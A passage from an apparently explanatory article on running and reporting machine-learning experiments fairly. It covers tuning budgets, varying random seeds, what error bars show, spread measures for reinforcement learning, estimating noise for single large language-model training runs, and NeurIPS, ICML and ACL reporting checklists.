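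The table adds two plans. It assumes that the true scores of a method's configurations also have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the team draws the configurations at random.

| Plan for each method | Winner's real lead over an average configuration | Standard error, chosen configurations | Standard error, methods after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 configurations, 3 final seeds | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
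| 20 configurations, 10 final seeds | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 configurations, 20 final seeds | 2.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Five separate searches of 5 configurations, 1 final seed each | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

If the team tries 27 configurations with 3 seeds, a difference has to reach about 4.5 points to be significant, compared with 1.3 points for the plan with 20 seeds. If the team tries only 10 configurations, it loses about two thirds of a point of tuned performance and can't tell how the methods would compare after a longer search, which could favour a method with few good configurations. Trying 20 configurations and using 10 final seeds is a reasonable compromise, since the best of 20 is nearly as good as the best of 27.

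The last column applies to claims about the methods, so it also includes the uncertainty about which configuration a search will pick. Only repeating the whole search reduces that uncertainty, but with 60 runs, each search would be too small to tune well.

### Which sources of randomness should change?

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much is lost by searching for hyperparameters only once, using five supervised learning tasks that included image classification and language tasks. Getting 100 results with a new search for each took 1,070 hours, while searching once and then training 100 times took 21 hours.

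The cheaper results all share one choice of hyperparameters, so their errors are correlated. If each result has variance v and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k results is

$$\frac{v}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,v$$

If k results each have variance v and every pair has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance of their mean never falls below ρv, however large k is. Their mean is therefore at most as precise as the mean of 1/ρ independent results. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred runs give a less precise mean than two independent runs would.

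Varying more sources of randomness lowers the correlation between results without extra compute. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, which was common practice, the precision was at best that of two independent results. When they also varied the other sources, including the split between training and test data, and kept only the hyperparameters fixed, the precision matched that of 2 to 100 independent results, depending on the task. The choice of data was the largest source of variation they found.

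These figures may not apply to reinforcement learning, but the formula does. A team training a language model could use a different random subset of the training prompts and a new data order for each run. If the team is making a claim about the whole training recipe, it should also repeat the supervised stage.

*Empirical Design* recommends giving both methods the same random conditions. A team can do this by keeping as much as possible the same within each pair of runs, while still changing as much as possible from one pair to the next. Setting one global seed may not be enough. If one method's network is larger, it draws more random numbers when training begins, so the environment starts in a different state. Using separate random generators for the model and the environment prevents this.

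Bouthillier and colleagues also suggest treating a difference as large enough to matter only if a run of the new method beats a run of the old one at least 75% of the time. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the new method's mean must be about 0.95 standard deviations higher. In their simulations, comparing single runs missed about 75% of differences that large, while a test of this probability with 50 runs missed about 30%. Noisier methods need a larger lead in points to pass, so a team that cares about a particular gain in accuracy should set its margin in points.

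### What should the error bars show?

A standard deviation tells a reader what to expect from one more run, while a standard error and a confidence interval describe the uncertainty of the average. If the measured standard deviation is 2 points, the three bars have these lengths on either side of the average:

| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
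| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

An unlabelled bar of 0.9 points could therefore be a standard error from 5 runs or a confidence interval from 20. Standard-error bars make results look the most precise, and *Empirical Design* advises against plotting them. With three runs, a bar of one standard error on each side of the mean contains the true average only about 58% of the time. If two methods have five runs each and their standard-error bars just touch, the p-value is about 0.2.

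Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between methods. When the intervals just touch with five runs per method, the p-value is about 0.004, so many significant differences have overlapping intervals. The clearest plot shows the difference between the methods with its own confidence interval.

Even a correctly labelled standard deviation can hide failures. Suppose 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so an error bar of one standard deviation runs from 193 to 927 and leaves out every failed run. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO 100 times to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and the standard deviation bar didn't reach them. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated robot tasks, and a standard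 test rejected a normal distribution for about two thirds of the sets of scores.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure called min-max IPR-90, which is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a percentage of the range of possible scores. If those percentiles are 300 and 900 on a task scored from 0 to 1,000, the measure is 60%. For learning curves, they rank whole runs by average score during training, highlight the curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and draw the others faintly. The usual plot averages all runs at each step, which can produce a curve that no run followed.

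They used these tools to compare DQN with Rainbow on five Atari games. The average IPR-90 was 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow, so runs varied by similar amounts. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 49% of the score range and DQN's 95th percentile averaged 28%, so even Rainbow's poor runs generally beat DQN's good ones. Reports need to give a typical score alongside this measure, because a method that always fails has a very small spread. For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood left 27 of 48 tasks out of one comparison of spreads.

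Percentiles are less suitable when each run is expensive, as with large language models, because a team can afford only a few. The range from the lowest to the highest of n scores contains, on average, a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the scores of all possible runs, which is half for three runs and two thirds for five. *Empirical Design* recommends tolerance intervals, which widen the percentiles to allow for this uncertainty. But without assuming a shape for the distribution, a team needs at least 46 runs to be 95% confident that such an interval contains at least 90% of all possible runs. With three or five runs, plotting each score as a dot is better.

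### When a second large run is unaffordable

The largest training runs cost so much that a team may be able to do only one. Fitting a curve to that run can at least make better use of its data. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this approach. They tested each model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers per problem, and fitted

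$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here R is accuracy after an amount of compute C, R₀ is the starting accuracy and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Because the fit uses many checkpoints, noise in any one of them matters less. The curve also separates how good a method eventually gets from how fast it improves. In these experiments, small batches of prompts looked better than large ones early on but had a lower ceiling.

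A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for one model with 8 billion parameters predicted an accuracy ceiling of 0.645, and accuracy stayed close to the curve up to 100,000 hours. But all the points come from one run, so the close fit shows that this run was predictable, not that another seed would have had the same ceiling.

To measure variation between runs, Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe, ScaleRL, three times at a smaller scale. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they used 0.02 as the margin for judging differences between other runs.

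That margin of 0.02 is probably too small. Three ceilings that vary by ±0.015 have a standard deviation of about 0.013 to 0.015, and the standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large. Two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than 0.02 about three times in ten. A test at the 5% level needs a margin of about 0.04, or more if we account for estimating the standard deviation from only three runs. The 0.02 margin also comes from a stable recipe, whereas the study's original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours.

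Some of the findings would pass the stricter margin. For example, using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But when Khatri and colleagues reverted parts of ScaleRL one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling, so they compared B instead. B was 2.01 with ScaleRL's loss function and 1.77 with an older one. They say the error margin of B is difficult to estimate, so it is hard to tell whether this gap is more than noise.

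Repeating the comparison on a smaller model takes less compute, but the team must then assume that the ranking and the spread carry over to the large one. Early results can also be misleading. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that a high score after supervised fine-tuning did not reliably predict a high score after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k with a large k, both measured before reinforcement learning, were much better predictors, improving the rank correlation with the final result by up to 0.5.

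A team can also estimate some of the noise by continuing the large run several times from a state saved near the end, as Feng and colleagues did with a small model. Five continuations of the last tenth of training use half as much compute as a full run. Their spread leaves out differences that arise earlier in training, so it probably understates the spread between full runs.

If none of this is possible, the team can limit its claim to the trained models, for example "Our model scored 3 points higher than theirs on these questions". The team can support that claim with repeated tests alone.

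### What conferences ask authors to state

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, rejects papers without review if they lack its checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and briefly justify the answer. They can answer "no" if they have a good reason, such as the instructions' example that error bars would take too much compute. Under limitations, NeurIPS asks authors to consider how far their claims reach if they used only a few runs or datasets. A paper based on one run can therefore meet the requirements if its authors disclose that.

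According to Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, the 2023 version of the question about error bars asked whether authors had reported them, for example across random seeds. The 2024 version added that authors should make clear which sources of variability the bars capture. Recht thinks it is worth checking whether a result is stable or wildly variable, but criticises the growing list of statistical rules. The 2024 addition is still useful for comparisons of training methods, because some bars cover training seeds and others cover only the test questions.

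ICML (2024), another large conference, based its guidelines on the NeurIPS checklist from 2022. Two other checklists, ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) for research on language processing and one from McGill University, are more specific about tuning. Both have items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the range of each hyperparameter and the method of choosing the best configuration. These items make a comparison easier to judge, but they don't set a minimum number of seeds or require equal tuning.

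The 2026 NeurIPS reviewing guidelines include a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. Papers in this category must meet a high bar for originality. Negative results have a separate category.

### A reporting checklist

- The claim and the smallest difference that matters, as the team wrote them before tuning, with any later changes.
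- For each method, the number of configurations and tuning runs, the range of every hyperparameter, and the rule for choosing the winner.
- The number of final training seeds, what each seed changed, and the score of every final run.
- Any run that failed or that the team left out, with the reason.
- The number of test questions, answers per question and repeated tests, with the sampling settings and the rule for choosing checkpoints.
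- The difference between the methods with an interval, the type of interval, and the sources of variation it covers.
- The total compute for each method, including tuning.
- For a single large run, the source of the noise estimate and the reason to think it applies at that scale.
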